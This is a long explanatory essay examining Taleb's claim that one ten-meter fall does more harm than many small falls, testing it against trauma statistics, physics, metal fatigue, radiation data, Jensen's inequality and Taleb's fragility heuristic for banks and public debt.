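# Taleb's ten-meter fall: when one large shock does more harm than many small ones

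## What does the ten-meter fall show, and where does it come from?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who teaches risk engineering at New York University, writes about rare events and the damage they do. One of his standard examples is a fall from ten meters, which injures a person more than ten times as much as a fall from one meter. Taleb considers this disproportionate harm the mark of fragility, whether in a human body, a coffee cup or a bank. One large shock does more harm to anything fragile in this sense than many small shocks that add up to the same size.

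The plainest version appears in *To Stewart Brand* (2013), a letter in which Taleb proposes a way of dealing with risks to the planet to Brand, who co-founded the Long Now Foundation. Before discussing policy, Taleb argues that the harm from a fall grows faster than its height. A ten-meter fall would injure him more than ten times as much as a one-meter fall, and more than a thousand times as much as a one-centimeter fall. Each extra meter "hurts me more than the previous one", Taleb writes, until the fall is high enough to destroy him.

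The illustration is older than the letter and comes from a chapter of *Antifragile*, which Random House published in November 2012. A draft from May of that year, *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (Taleb, 2012), described a jump rather than a fall, comparing thirty feet with three, and added that thirty feet seems to be about the height at which a free fall kills. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012), from that August, compared the thirty-foot jump with a jump of one millimeter as part of an argument that anything still in one piece must respond nonlinearly to shocks. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014), a paper on when society should refuse a risk outright, uses almost the same wording as the letter.

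### Stones, cars and wine

The chapter takes its title from a story that Taleb attributes to the Midrash Tehillim, a rabbinic commentary on the Psalms, though he suspects it is older. A king, furious with his son, swears to crush him with a large stone. He later calms down, but a king who breaks an oath is unfit to rule. An adviser suggests cutting the stone into tiny pebbles and pelting the boy with them. The total weight of stone is the same, so the king can keep his word without killing his son.

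In the book, Taleb writes that a ten-pound stone thrown at someone's head does more than twice the harm of a five-pound stone and more than five times the harm of a two-pound stone, according to the passage copied out in Pearson's *Antifragile Summary and Book Notes* (2013). In the draft, the smallest stone weighed one pound, so five was the wrong multiple. Taleb also changed the conclusion. In the draft, he gave being hurt far more by extreme events than by a run of middling ones as the only definition of fragility. In the book, he writes that there is "no other way to be fragile", which reads more like a claim about the world.

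After the example of the stones, Taleb's draft gives several everyday cases. Driving a car into a wall at 50 miles per hour does more damage than driving it into the same wall ten times at 5. Drinking seven bottles of wine in one sitting, and water for the other six days, does more harm than drinking a bottle a day for a week. Dropping a porcelain cup one foot does more than twelve times the damage of dropping it one inch.

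All of these cases depend on the small shocks staying separate. In the letter, the pebbles arrive "serially", and a thousand pebbles dropped on someone's head at once would do more harm. Spreading the wine over a week gives the liver time to recover between bottles. Taleb states this condition himself when he discusses pollution, advising that we split up sources of harm "provided these don't interact". Even separate small shocks may do lasting damage, and *Big is Fragile*, a study of large dams by Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016), objects that Taleb underplays cumulative damage.

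### The rule, and why Taleb calls it concave

In the letter, Taleb generalizes from the fall to anything fragile that has not yet broken. A single shock of size X harms it more than k shocks of size X/k, up to the point of breaking. For example, when X is ten meters and k is ten, one ten-meter fall does more harm than ten one-meter falls.

It helps to have a name for the relation between shock and harm. A harm function is a rule that gives the harm done by a shock of each size, with harm counted as a positive number. Write it h. The general rule is then

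h(X) > k × h(X/k), for every whole number k above 1 and every X short of the breaking point.

The limit at the end is there because harm cannot accelerate forever. Taleb (2018) writes in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* that harm slows down and levels off once a thing is totally broken. If a fall of fifty meters would kill a person, a fall of a hundred would do no more harm. If falls start to kill at about thirty feet, as Taleb supposed in the draft, then the ten-meter fall is right at the edge of the range that the rule covers.

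If you plot harm against the size of the shock, the curve for the fall bends upward, because each extra meter hurts more than the one before. Mathematicians call such a curve convex, and they call a curve concave when each extra unit adds less than the last. Yet Taleb uses the word "concave" in the heading of the letter's opening section, and in most of his writing he describes fragile things as concave.

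The difference comes from the sign given to harm. Traders count gains as positive and losses as negative, so a payoff that records harm is the harm function turned upside down, which makes a convex curve concave. In a footnote to *Working With Convex Responses* (2022), a paper on cancer treatment, Taleb and West explain that harm is convex when counted as positive and concave when counted as negative. Taleb and Douady count harm as negative in their general rule for a coffee cup, so their inequality points the other way, and one big shock yields a lower number than n small ones.

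Taleb was already asking readers whether their payoff was convex or concave in his 2011 answer to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?*, before he came up with the example of the fall. His letter to Brand is a little confusing about which shape is which. Taleb tells Brand to put harm on the vertical axis and says that the plot then curves inward, "hence the 'concave' shape", but the curve is concave only if harm increases down the page. The draft chapter has a simpler way to remember the terms, in which a convex curve looks like a smile and a concave curve like a frown.

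Some things benefit more from one large shock than from many small ones. Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that gain from variability, whereas fragile things are harmed by it and robust things are barely affected. His example is weightlifting. Lifting a hundred pounds once builds more strength than lifting fifty pounds twice, and far more than lifting one pound a hundred times, until the lifter nears the weight at which the muscles fail. Convex harm therefore indicates fragility, while a convex benefit like this one indicates antifragility. The two are not exact opposites, because Taleb and West also require an antifragile thing to be protected against extreme loss, since "to do well one must first survive".

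### Putting numbers on the fall

Suppose harm equals the square of the fall's height in meters. No one has measured injury on such a scale, and we use the square only to keep the arithmetic easy. A ten-meter fall then scores 10 × 10 = 100. A one-meter fall scores 1, and ten of them score 10, so the single large fall does ten times the harm of the ten small ones. Each extra meter also adds more harm than the one before it. The second meter adds 3 points, and the tenth adds 19.

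Other harm functions give other verdicts. The table compares four ways of falling ten meters in total.

| Falls | Harm = height squared | Harm = height | Harm = square root of height |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 m | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Two of 5 m | 50 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Ten of 1 m | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A thousand of 1 cm | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

If harm is proportional to height, dividing the fall into smaller ones doesn't change the total harm. If harm grows with the square root of height, which is concave, dividing the fall increases the total harm. In general, when harm equals height raised to the power p, one large fall does k^(p−1) times the harm of k equal smaller falls that add up to the same height. For k = 10, that is ten times the harm at p = 2 and a hundred times at p = 3.

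Taleb makes two claims about the fall. One is that each additional meter hurts more than the previous one, which is convexity. The other is that one large shock does more harm than many small ones. The first claim implies the second if a fall of zero does zero harm. The harm curve then starts at the origin and, because it is convex, lies below the straight line from there to the point for the ten-meter fall. A one-meter fall therefore does less than a tenth of the harm of a ten-meter fall. If every fall did an extra 15 points of harm, whatever its height, the curve would be just as convex, but ten one-meter falls would do 160 points of harm in total and the ten-meter fall would do 115.

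Showing that one big fall is worse than ten small ones does not show that each meter hurts more than the last. Suppose harm equals height squared up to eight meters, and each meter after that adds 12 points. The eighth meter adds 15 points and the ninth adds only 12, so harm is not convex. A ten-meter fall still scores 88, against 50 for two five-meter falls and 10 for ten one-meter falls, and it does more harm than every other even split as well. For a large fall to be worse than an even split, the average harm per meter needs to keep rising, which is a weaker condition than convexity.

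### Where the extra harm comes from

A ten-meter fall involves the same total energy as ten one-meter falls, so total energy does not explain why it does more harm. Ignoring air resistance, the energy of a falling body at impact equals its mass times gravity times the height of the fall. For an 80-kilogram person falling ten meters, that is 80 × 9.8 × 10, or 7,840 joules. A one-meter fall releases 784 joules, so ten of them also release 7,840.

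If we count momentum (mass times speed) instead, the small falls together look worse than the large one. Impact speed grows only with the square root of height, so a ten-meter fall ends at 14 meters per second (about 50 kilometers per hour) and a one-meter fall at about 4.4. Ten one-meter falls therefore add up to more than three times the momentum of one ten-meter fall.

The extra harm must therefore come from how the body responds. A person who can absorb 784 joules without lasting injury can do so ten times, given time to recover, but may not be able to absorb 7,840 joules at once. This fits Taleb's remark that a shock may do no harm at one level and harm at a higher one. It also makes the centimeter comparison less surprising, because if a one-centimeter fall causes no injury, a ten-meter fall does more harm than a thousand such falls, or any other number of them.

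The stone and wine examples, like the fall, keep the total dose fixed and change only how it is divided. A thousand pebbles carry the same total energy as the stone they came from, provided they fly at the same speed. The wine comparison has equal amounts of alcohol on both sides.

The car example differs because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a crash at 50 miles per hour releases a hundred times the energy of a crash at 5. For a car of 1,500 kilograms, that is about 375,000 joules against 3,750. Ten slow crashes release 37,500 joules in total, a tenth of the energy of the fast one. Even if damage were strictly proportional to the energy absorbed, the fast crash would therefore do ten times as much damage as the ten slow ones combined. A real car may well also respond nonlinearly to that energy, but Taleb's comparison mixes the two effects.

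Whether harm is convex can thus depend on how one measures the shock. Damage proportional to energy rises in a straight line with height but curves steeply upward with speed. Taleb treats the choice of dose as hardly ambiguous, since any quantity will do, from pressure to temperature. That seems too quick, because with such damage, harm would be convex in his car example, measured by speed, but not in his fall example, measured by height. He is stricter about the response, which has to be a precise quantity, such as a change in life expectancy. Where nobody can put a number on it, the analysis does not apply. "Ten times as badly" therefore needs a scale of injury on which ten times means something. The chance of dying and days in hospital are both candidates, and they need not curve in the same way.

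## Is harm really nonlinear, in falls and elsewhere?

Trauma researchers have compared the height of falls with the risk of death and the length of hospital stays. Between about six and twenty meters, the death rates mostly support Taleb's claim that harm rises disproportionately with height. The lengths of hospital stays don't support it, partly because the people worst hurt by high falls die before they can be admitted.

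### Deaths by height

*Some patients live after trauma* (Smith, Amberger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the records of 97 people who reached a Bronx trauma center, alive or dead, after falling 20 feet or more. All 40 who fell 20 feet survived, as did 16 of the 18 who fell 30 feet, seven of the 12 who fell 50 feet, and six of the 12 who fell 60 feet. Nobody survived a fall of 70 feet or more.

These counts allow a rough test of Taleb's rule, which compares falls that add up to the same height. Falls from 60 feet killed half of the patients. Two 30-foot falls, each with a 2-in-18 chance of death, would kill about 21 percent, assuming full recovery in between. At the observed rate, three 20-foot falls would kill nobody. The samples are tiny, though, and a true death rate of 7 percent at 20 feet could produce no deaths among 40 people. At that rate, three falls would kill about 20 percent, still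 far fewer than one 60-foot fall.

Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to these patients and estimated that half of people die in a fall of 48 feet (14.6 meters), compared with 40 feet in earlier research. They counted each story of a building as 10 feet. They say the estimate would rise to 68 feet if stories were 12 feet high, but raising 48 by a fifth gives only about 58. The 48-foot estimate fits better than 68 feet with the forensic literature that Bell, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Bodies bounce*. In that literature, just over half of people die after falling onto solid ground from the fourth floor (roughly 14 meters), and the vast majority die from the fifth or sixth floor up.

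There is no sharp cutoff for death from a fall, and the half-lethal height is above the thirty feet, or about nine meters, that Taleb took as the apparent cutoff in his draft chapter. Most of the Bronx patients who fell thirty feet survived, while many people die from much shorter falls. *Fatal Free Falls* used scans and autopsies to study 79 deaths. The median fall was 7 meters, and a quarter of the victims had fallen 3 meters or less. One of the *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes 137 people who survived free falls of up to 275 feet. A ten-meter fall is therefore some way below the half-lethal height, so Taleb's rule has a better chance of holding there than his own cutoff would suggest.

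The outcome of a fall depends on more than its height. In *Prognostic factors in victims of falls from height*, Lapostolle, Gere and colleagues (2005) studied 287 people near Paris who had fallen at least three meters and were enrolled at the scene by emergency doctors. A third died. The median fall was five floors among the dead and two among the survivors. Of those who landed on hard ground, 39 percent died, compared with 22 percent on soft ground, presumably because soft ground gives way and stops the body more gradually. Landing position mattered even more. About 6 percent of those who landed on their feet died, compared with 44 percent of those who landed on their heads.

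The risk of dying from a fall also depends on age. *Falls from Height* (Casati, Granieri et al., 2020) followed 948 patients at a Milan hospital. Among those aged 18 to 64, 7 percent died, compared with 21 percent of those aged 65 or over. The paper concluded that height may not predict death in the older group. I would give that conclusion little weight, because there were only 164 older patients and the estimated effect of each meter was similar in both groups (9 and 12 percent higher odds of death).

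### Who is missing from hospital records

Some hospital figures, taken at face value, contradict Taleb. Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Height of Fall on Mortality in Patients with Fall Accidents*, examined 8,699 adults admitted to a hospital in Taiwan. Of those who fell less than a meter, 2.5 percent died, compared with 5.5 percent of those who fell more than six meters. In Milan, Casati and colleagues describe the death rate as growing linearly with height, and found that each extra meter raised the odds of death by 16 percent. Nine extra meters would multiply the odds by 1.16⁹, or about 3.8, so a ten-meter fall would be less than four times as deadly as a one-meter fall.

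But hospital samples leave out people who fall a meter and walk away unhurt, and they miss many of the deaths. Both of these studies excluded anyone who died at the scene, and in the Paris study 70 percent of deaths happened before the victim reached a hospital. Muneshige, Miyagi and colleagues (2022), in *The Relationship Between Falling Distance and Trauma Severity Among Fall Injury Survivors*, acknowledge both gaps in their own sample.

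Leaving out the people who weren't hurt makes the biggest difference. If one in 10,000 one-meter falls (an invented figure) put someone in the hospital, and 2.5 percent of those patients died, the risk of death per fall would be one in 400,000. The patients also differ. In Taiwan, those admitted after low falls were older and had more chronic illness than those admitted after high falls. The Milan estimate compares patients with similar head and chest injuries, which removes much of the effect of height, because high falls kill largely by causing such injuries.

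Taleb's ten-to-one comparison still seems to hold, at least for deaths. About 11 percent of the Bronx patients who fell thirty feet died. A one-meter fall would have to kill about one person in 90 to be a tenth as deadly, and people jump off one-meter walls all the time without dying at anything like that rate.

Hospital stays, by contrast, grew more slowly than the height of the fall when Muneshige and colleagues compared 65 survivors of falls below and above six meters. The lower falls averaged 3.4 meters, with an average stay of 27 days, while the higher falls averaged 11.5 meters, with an average stay of 40 days. The height more than tripled, but the stay grew by less than half. At these averages, three of the lower falls lead to about twice as many days in hospital as one of the higher falls. However, the comparison leaves out anyone killed by a high fall, so it is little help in judging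 the overall harm that high falls do.

Recorded fall heights are often guesses. In *Accuracy of Height Estimation Among Bystanders*, people tended to underestimate heights, and the greater the height, the more they underestimated it. If hospital records share this bias, the recorded heights of the highest falls will be closer together than the true heights, and harm will appear to accelerate with height more than it does.

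### The survival argument

Taleb's main argument for nonlinearity, which doesn't depend on injury data, is that small shocks vastly outnumber large ones, so anything harmed in proportion to the size of each shock would already have broken. Taleb and Douady write that if a one-millimeter jump did a proportional fraction of the damage of a thirty-foot jump, a person would die within hours from touching objects and pacing around the living room. Taleb and colleagues make the same argument about a coffee cup, which would soon fall apart if each of the millions of small earthquakes recorded every year did it a little damage.

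If we count each step as a one-millimeter bump, 10,000 steps add up to ten meters. If harm were linear, walking that much in a day would do as much harm as a ten-meter fall. Nobody could survive such a fall every day for long, yet people walk 10,000 steps a day for decades.

That is good evidence that a one-millimeter bump does less than a ten-thousandth of the harm of a ten-meter fall, but not that each extra meter does more harm than the last.

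The argument also depends on how much the small shocks add up to, which makes earthquakes a poor example. Taleb and Douady cite about 3 million earthquakes a year below magnitude 2, and contrast them with those of magnitude 6 and above that make the news. But the magnitude scale is logarithmic, and a magnitude-6 earthquake releases about a million times the energy of a magnitude-2 one. All 3 million small ones together therefore release less energy than three of magnitude 6, and more than a hundred at least that large occur in a typical year. Even if harm were strictly proportional to energy, the large earthquakes would cause nearly all of it. So we can learn very little about the shape of a cup's harm function from the fact that it survives the small ones.

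### Repair and spacing

More fundamentally, the argument assumes that damage accumulates without repair. But bodies heal, and one that heals fast enough could survive many small shocks even if harm were linear.

Suppose each millimeter of falling does one unit of damage, whether it comes in one fall or many, and a person dies on reaching 8,000 units. Ten thousand steps, each with a one-millimeter drop, do 625 units of damage an hour when spread over 16 waking hours. If the body repairs 700 units an hour, the damage never builds up. A ten-meter fall does 10,000 units at once. The person therefore survives the day of walking but not the fall, even though damage in this example is exactly proportional to height.

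With repair, the spacing of falls matters as well as their size. Ten one-meter falls within ten minutes also do 10,000 units of damage, and the body has time to repair only about 117 of them, so they kill too. One such fall a day would be survivable, because an otherwise resting body would repair the damage in under an hour and a half. If small falls instead did almost no damage, crowding them together would hardly matter. Both explanations fit the survival of people who walk around every day, but varying the time between shocks of a fixed size could distinguish the two.

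Dying at a threshold is itself a nonlinear response, as Taleb might reply, but in this example one large shock is worse than many small ones only when the small ones come slowly enough. The 2014 paper on the precautionary principle partly concedes this by tying fragility to "the ability to withstand small impacts and recover from them", but it never separates withstanding impacts from recovering from them. The survival argument is stronger for a coffee cup than for a person, because a cup can't heal.

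### Small shocks that add up

Metal can't heal either, and small loads do wear it out. Repeated loading grows tiny cracks until the part breaks, a process engineers call fatigue. For welded steel joints, Eurocode 3, the European standard for steel structures, assumes over much of the range that the number of load cycles a joint can take falls with the cube of the stress. Doubling the stress therefore does eight times the damage per cycle, so harm is steeply convex.

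Small cycles can still do most of the damage. If a bridge carries a hundred light trucks for every heavy one, and each light truck causes half the stress and so an eighth of the damage, the light trucks together do 12.5 times as much damage as the heavy one. The standard sets a stress level below which it counts no damage, and Taleb's reasoning suits loads that small. But Taleb and Douady also call us "necessarily immune" to the cumulative effect of small shocks. That doesn't follow from convexity, which makes each small shock disproportionately mild but doesn't prevent enough of them from breaking something.

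Head impacts in American football are a more troubling case. Chronic traumatic encephalopathy is a degenerative brain disease that doctors can confirm only after death. Daneshvar and colleagues (2023), writing in *Nature Communications*, studied 631 former players whose brains had been donated, and estimated their lifetime head impacts from helmet-sensor data for each position and level of play. A player's number of concussions did not predict the disease. The best predictor was the combined acceleration of all the estimated impacts, most of which would have been too mild to cause a concussion. This sum is a linear measure of exposure, because it counts ten blows the same as one blow ten times as hard. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that small blows do the brain no harm, though it doesn't prove that harm is linear, and donated brains are not a random sample.

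Scientists have long disputed the shape of the curve for radiation. Safety rules generally assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses. Critics argue that cells repair the damage from small doses, so there may be a dose below which radiation does no harm. In a *BMJ* study of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, Richardson and colleagues (2023) found that the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52 percent per gray of accumulated dose. (A gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue.) Among workers with less than a tenth of a gray, the estimated rise per gray was about twice as steep, though much less certain. A convex curve would be shallower at low doses. The study lacked individual smoking records, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it is substantial evidence against a safe threshold.

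If the linear view is right, radiation is also a counterexample to the survival argument. Someone who absorbs a thousandth of a gray a year from cosmic rays and the ground would absorb 0.08 gray over 80 years. If each gray raises the rate of death from solid cancers by 52 percent, that dose would raise it by about 4 percent. Almost everyone would survive this, even though the harm is proportional to dose. The survival argument therefore rules out linear harm only when the total harm from small shocks would already have killed us.

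### Where the curve flattens

Death is the most harm a fall can do to one person, so the harm curve has to flatten eventually. *Survival following a vertical free fall from 300 feet*, a case report on a rock climber, cites a study of 287 fall victims in which everyone who fell eight stories or more died.

Lapostolle et al. and Casati et al. both used the usual statistical model, logistic regression, in which each extra unit of height multiplies the odds of death by the same amount. This always produces an S-shaped curve, which bends upward until the risk of death reaches 50% and downward after that, whatever the data look like. The upward bend in these curves is therefore not independent evidence for Taleb, and the raw counts from the Bronx are a better test.

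Once the risk of death starts to level off with height, splitting a fall into smaller ones can make things worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 15-meter fall kills 50 percent of people and a 30-meter fall kills 70 percent. Someone who takes two 15-meter falls, recovering fully in between, has a 25 percent chance of surviving both, so the two falls together kill 75 percent of people, more than the single 30-meter fall. Real falls onto hard ground probably don't behave like this, because a 30-meter fall kills nearly everyone.

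The ceiling matters more when different people take the falls. Suppose a ten-meter fall kills 20 percent of people, another invented figure. One person who takes ten such falls, with full recovery between them, has about an 89 percent chance of dying, still lower than the near-certain death from a single 100-meter fall. But if ten people each fall ten meters, we should expect two deaths, while one person falling 100 meters can add only one.

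## How does Taleb define fragility, and what has Jensen's inequality to do with it?

According to Taleb, a fragile thing suffers more harm when shocks are more uneven, even if their average size stays the same. Jensen's inequality, a theorem published by the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen in 1906, connects this claim to the fall.

### From Jensen's inequality to the fall

Jensen proved that, for a convex function, the average of the outputs is at least the output of the average input. If h is the harm function, X is a shock of random size and E[ ] stands for the average, then

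E[h(X)] ≥ h(E[X]).

This is because a convex harm curve never dips below a straight line that touches it at the average shock. The line's average height over all the shocks equals its height at the average shock, where it meets the curve. The curve's average height must therefore be at least its height at the average shock.

Now compare two series of ten falls. One person falls one meter ten times, and another falls ten meters once and zero meters nine times. The average height is one meter in both series, so Jensen's inequality gives

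[h(10) + 9 × h(0)] / 10 ≥ h(1).

If a fall of zero meters does no harm, this becomes h(10) ≥ 10 × h(1), which is Taleb's comparison. The two sides are equal only if the curve is a straight line from zero to ten meters.

The inequality also applies to less extreme cases. If harm is height squared, someone who always falls five meters suffers 25 points per fall. Someone with an even chance of falling zero or ten meters suffers (0 + 100)/2 = 50 points on average, although the average height is still five meters. With this harm function, the extra harm always equals the variance of the height (the average squared distance from the mean), which here is 25.

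The reasoning doesn't work in reverse. Suppose a cup is unharmed by falls of less than eight meters and shatters in any fall of eight meters or more, which we count as a harm of 1. One ten-meter fall then does more harm than ten one-meter falls, as Taleb's comparison requires. But if we always drop such cups from nine meters, the harm is 1 every time, while an even chance of seven or eleven meters gives an average harm of 0.5. Variability helps here because half of the cups survive.

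Varying the height of a fall can lower the average harm even when harm keeps rising, so the problem remains even though Taleb could reply that his rule stops at the breaking point and that nine meters is past it. In the earlier example, harm grows by only 12 points a meter above eight meters, yet Taleb's rule still holds. An eight-meter fall scores 64, while an even chance of falling seven or nine meters averages (49 + 76)/2 = 62.5.

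Taleb and Douady miss this gap. They start from the rule that one large shock does more harm than n small ones, and infer that harm is convex at the size of the small shock. If the harm function is smooth and starts at zero, the rule prevents the curve from bending downward at zero, but it doesn't guarantee convexity for larger shocks. Taleb and West validly argue the other way, from convexity to the rule.

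### The formal definition

Taleb and Douady's definition of fragility is about how outcomes are distributed, and it doesn't mention the shape of a harm curve at all. They count losses as negative and pick a center, Ω, and a threshold below it, K, beyond which the damage is serious. They then measure the expected shortfall, which is how far outcomes lie below the center on average, counting only those worse than K:

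ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, taken over all x below K,

where f(x) is the probability density of outcome x. If we count every outcome below the center instead, the same integral gives s⁻, the spread of the distribution's lower side. Fragility at K is the rate at which ξ grows as s⁻ grows.

For a normal distribution centered on zero, with K = −2, the shortfall is 0.054 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.119 when it is 1.2, so 20 percent more spread more than doubles the shortfall. The lower-side spread rises from 0.399 to 0.479. The fragility over this range is the increase in shortfall divided by the increase in lower-side spread, or about 0.82.

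The effect is larger further into the tail of the distribution, where the rare, extreme outcomes lie. With K = −3, the same 20 percent increase in spread multiplies the shortfall by almost five, from 0.0044 to 0.0210. Taleb worries so much about small errors in estimating volatility because an error that hardly matters near the center can make an estimate of extreme losses useless.

Fragility in this sense always depends on K. A bet that can lose only its stake has no fragility for any K below that loss, because no outcomes fall there. Taleb and Douady note that one exposure can be more fragile than another when K is near the center and much less fragile when K is far below it.

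### What the theorems prove

In the normal example, the outcome was the shock itself, so harm did not accelerate. A thing can therefore be somewhat fragile, by the formal definition, without any curvature. Curvature adds to the fragility. Suppose every unit of shock beyond −2 does two units of harm instead of one. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 then increases the shortfall from 0.062 to 0.143, a rise of 0.081, compared with 0.065 without curvature.

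Taleb and Douady's "fragility transfer theorem" generalizes this. It applies when the payoff is a smooth function of the shock, rises with it everywhere below the center, and leaves the center in place. Widening the distribution must also make the shock more likely to fall below any given level under the center. Under these conditions, the payoff is more fragile than the shock exactly when the weighted sum of its curvature below the center is negative, meaning the payoff is concave there on balance.

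The weights depend on K and on the distribution. In a second theorem, Taleb and Douady show that if K is far enough out, the weights are positive throughout the tail. A payoff that is concave in the tail and straight from there to the center is then always more fragile than the shock. For a normal distribution, "far enough" means at least 1.585 standard deviations below the center. The weights turn negative nearer the center, so concavity there reduces the measured fragility.

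They therefore use concavity to detect fragility, "not as a definition" of it. Taleb is less careful when he writes for a wider audience. In *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, a letter to *Nature*, he wrote that fragility can be defined as "an accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor". That definition treats a sign of fragility as fragility itself, and it leaves out things that respond linearly to wildly variable shocks.

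### A test that needs no probabilities

Nobody knows the true distribution of extreme shocks, so Taleb wanted a test that could do without one. His fragility heuristic, H, compares the payoff f of a middle shock α with the payoffs of a slightly larger and a slightly smaller one:

H = [f(α + Δ) + f(α − Δ)] / 2 − f(α).

A negative H indicates fragility, and an H of zero indicates a straight-line response. In the height-squared example, a middle fall of five meters with Δ = 5 gives H = −50 − (−25) = −25. For the shattering cup, H depends on both the height of the middle fall and Δ. It is +0.5 at nine meters with Δ = 2, zero at five meters with Δ = 2, and −0.5 at five meters with Δ = 5.

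In a budget example with invented figures, Taleb and Douady describe a government that expects 9 percent unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 percent the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 percent it would be 550 billion. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, so H is −112.5 billion. If 8 and 10 percent are equally likely, a government that treats its 9 percent forecast as certain will underestimate the expected deficit by 112.5 billion.

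*A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), applies H to stress tests, which simulate how a bank or a government would fare in a crisis. The tester runs the stress test with the original shock, then with shocks one typical deviation milder and one typical deviation harsher, and computes H from the three results. If H looks bad, the tester repeats the exercise elsewhere in the tail.

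They tried it on 12 large US banks, in a scenario of almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016. The first bank ended with capital of 1.639 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Slightly worse growth cut this to 0.373 percent, and slightly better growth raised it to 2.835 percent, which makes H −0.035. With growth changes of this size, H was negative for eight of the banks and zero or slightly positive for the other four. When lending, loan losses and income all shifted together, H was negative for all 12.

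H also ranked the banks differently from the ordinary stress test. Bank 6 ranked second by capital lost but eighth by fragility to growth, while Bank 3 ranked seventh by capital lost and first by fragility. This difference is useful if the model is right, but some of the curvature came from the model's assumptions, such as funding costs that rise faster as a bank's capital shrinks. The paper also did not test whether H predicted which banks would later get into trouble.

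For public debt, all seven countries in the study came out fragile. In the most fragile one, a large shortfall in growth raised the ratio of debt to GDP by 80.1 percentage points, while an equally large improvement lowered it by only 63.1. Because more debt is worse, a positive H indicates fragility here, and this country's H was 8.5. The direction of the result is not very surprising, because slow growth compounds over five years and shrinks the GDP in the ratio's denominator, so the arithmetic alone produces some convexity. The differences between countries are more informative, since H was only 1.1 in the least fragile.

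### When a wrong model still works

Taleb argues that H can be useful even if the model behind it is wrong. He compares it to a faulty tape measure, which gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. In a footnote of the IMF paper, Taleb and colleagues say this holds only if the distribution of losses has a single peak, the model's error does not change sign, and the higher-order differences do not have opposite effects. Taleb and Douady give a similar list, but say any one of its conditions is typically enough.

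These conditions partly concern the true distribution, which the user of H doesn't know. Even if they hold, the model may leave out something important. Taleb and Douady concede that H cannot detect a missing variable, such as the chance that the other party to a contract defaults. If a model makes losses proportional to the shock, H will be zero everywhere, even if the real losses would accelerate sharply.

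### Cancer doses and language agents

Cancer treatment is a natural place to use Jensen's inequality because doctors can choose how much a patient's doses vary. Taleb and West compare two equal doses with an uneven pair, such as 120 percent of the usual dose followed by 80 percent. In their model, a tumor grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the dose. The uneven pair leaves a smaller tumor if the average of its two growth rates is below the growth rate at the usual dose.

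Many drugs have an S-shaped response, convex at low doses and concave at high ones. Taleb and West plot one such curve, which reaches half its maximum at a dose of 10 and switches from convex to concave at about 9.8. Suppose this curve describes how much the drug slows a tumor's growth. Replacing two doses of 8 with doses of 9.6 and 6.4 raises the average effect from about 10 to 21 percent of the maximum. Replacing two doses of 12 with doses of 14.4 and 9.6 lowers it from 86 to 69 percent.

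They cite an experiment in which weekly doses of one class of drug reduced tumors more than daily doses with the same total. This fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because the longer gaps between doses could themselves affect the tumors, and the model assumes that the second dose works the same way as the first. Side effects may be convex too. If so, Jensen's inequality also implies that uneven dosing is more toxic, since the large dose adds more toxicity than the small one avoids.

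A recent attempt to apply the idea to artificial intelligence is harder to interpret. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) gave bank-risk questions to five language-model systems, most of which split the work among several agents. They then made the questions harder by adding contradictions, clutter, ambiguity and outdated information. Answer quality, as scored by an automatic judge, fell by about a third in every system. Yet all five had a positive "Jensen gap", which the paper treats as a sign that a system could learn to benefit from stress.

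De la Chica and colleagues acknowledge that the gap does not measure whether stress improved the answers. They estimated from the judge's scores how much stress each system had experienced, and these estimates were more spread out than the stress they had applied. Noise in the scores could produce some of that extra spread. The system with the largest gap also had the largest drop in quality. A test closer to Taleb's would compare the average quality at high and low stress with the quality at medium stress.

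### Mathematics or measurement?

In *Creative Resilience*, a review of *Antifragile* for *Nature* in November 2012, the science writer Michael Shermer suspected Taleb of hindsight and confirmation bias, especially about the dangers of size. Shermer (2012) wrote that it is easy to pick out large things that failed, such as mammoths and the bookseller Borders, but that many large mammals were doing fine, as were Apple and Google. He also complained that Taleb gave no checklist for companies or countries that want to prepare for rare shocks.

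Taleb replied that Shermer had misunderstood the concept. He wrote that the relation between fragility, convexity and sensitivity to disorder is mathematical and does not come from empirical data. We can measure an item's fragility without knowing its history, he argued, by assessing whether it is "accelerating towards harm or benefit". As for the checklist, he said the book contained about 50 such rules.

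Taleb is right that if a payoff is concave in the tail, and the theorem's other conditions hold, more variability makes extreme losses worse. Shermer's examples, such as surviving mammals, can't refute this, but they were about whether large companies and animals actually have concave payoffs, which no theorem can settle. That requires measuring the curvature or deriving it from a model based on evidence. The IMF working paper, for example, needed balance sheets and statistical estimates of how banks respond to recessions to compute H.

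### Objections to antifragility

Risk researchers have mostly argued about antifragility rather than the formal measure of fragility. Aven (2015) was largely favorable in *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications for the Practice of Risk*, and thought Taleb had added something important to risk analysis by stressing that systems need some variation and risk to improve later.

Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026) argue in *Beyond Resilience*, a paper on the security of critical infrastructure, that a convex payoff alone is not enough to make a system antifragile. They also require the system to perform better when the same kind of shock returns. A financial option can gain from volatility, but it does not adapt as a muscle does when it grows after exercise.

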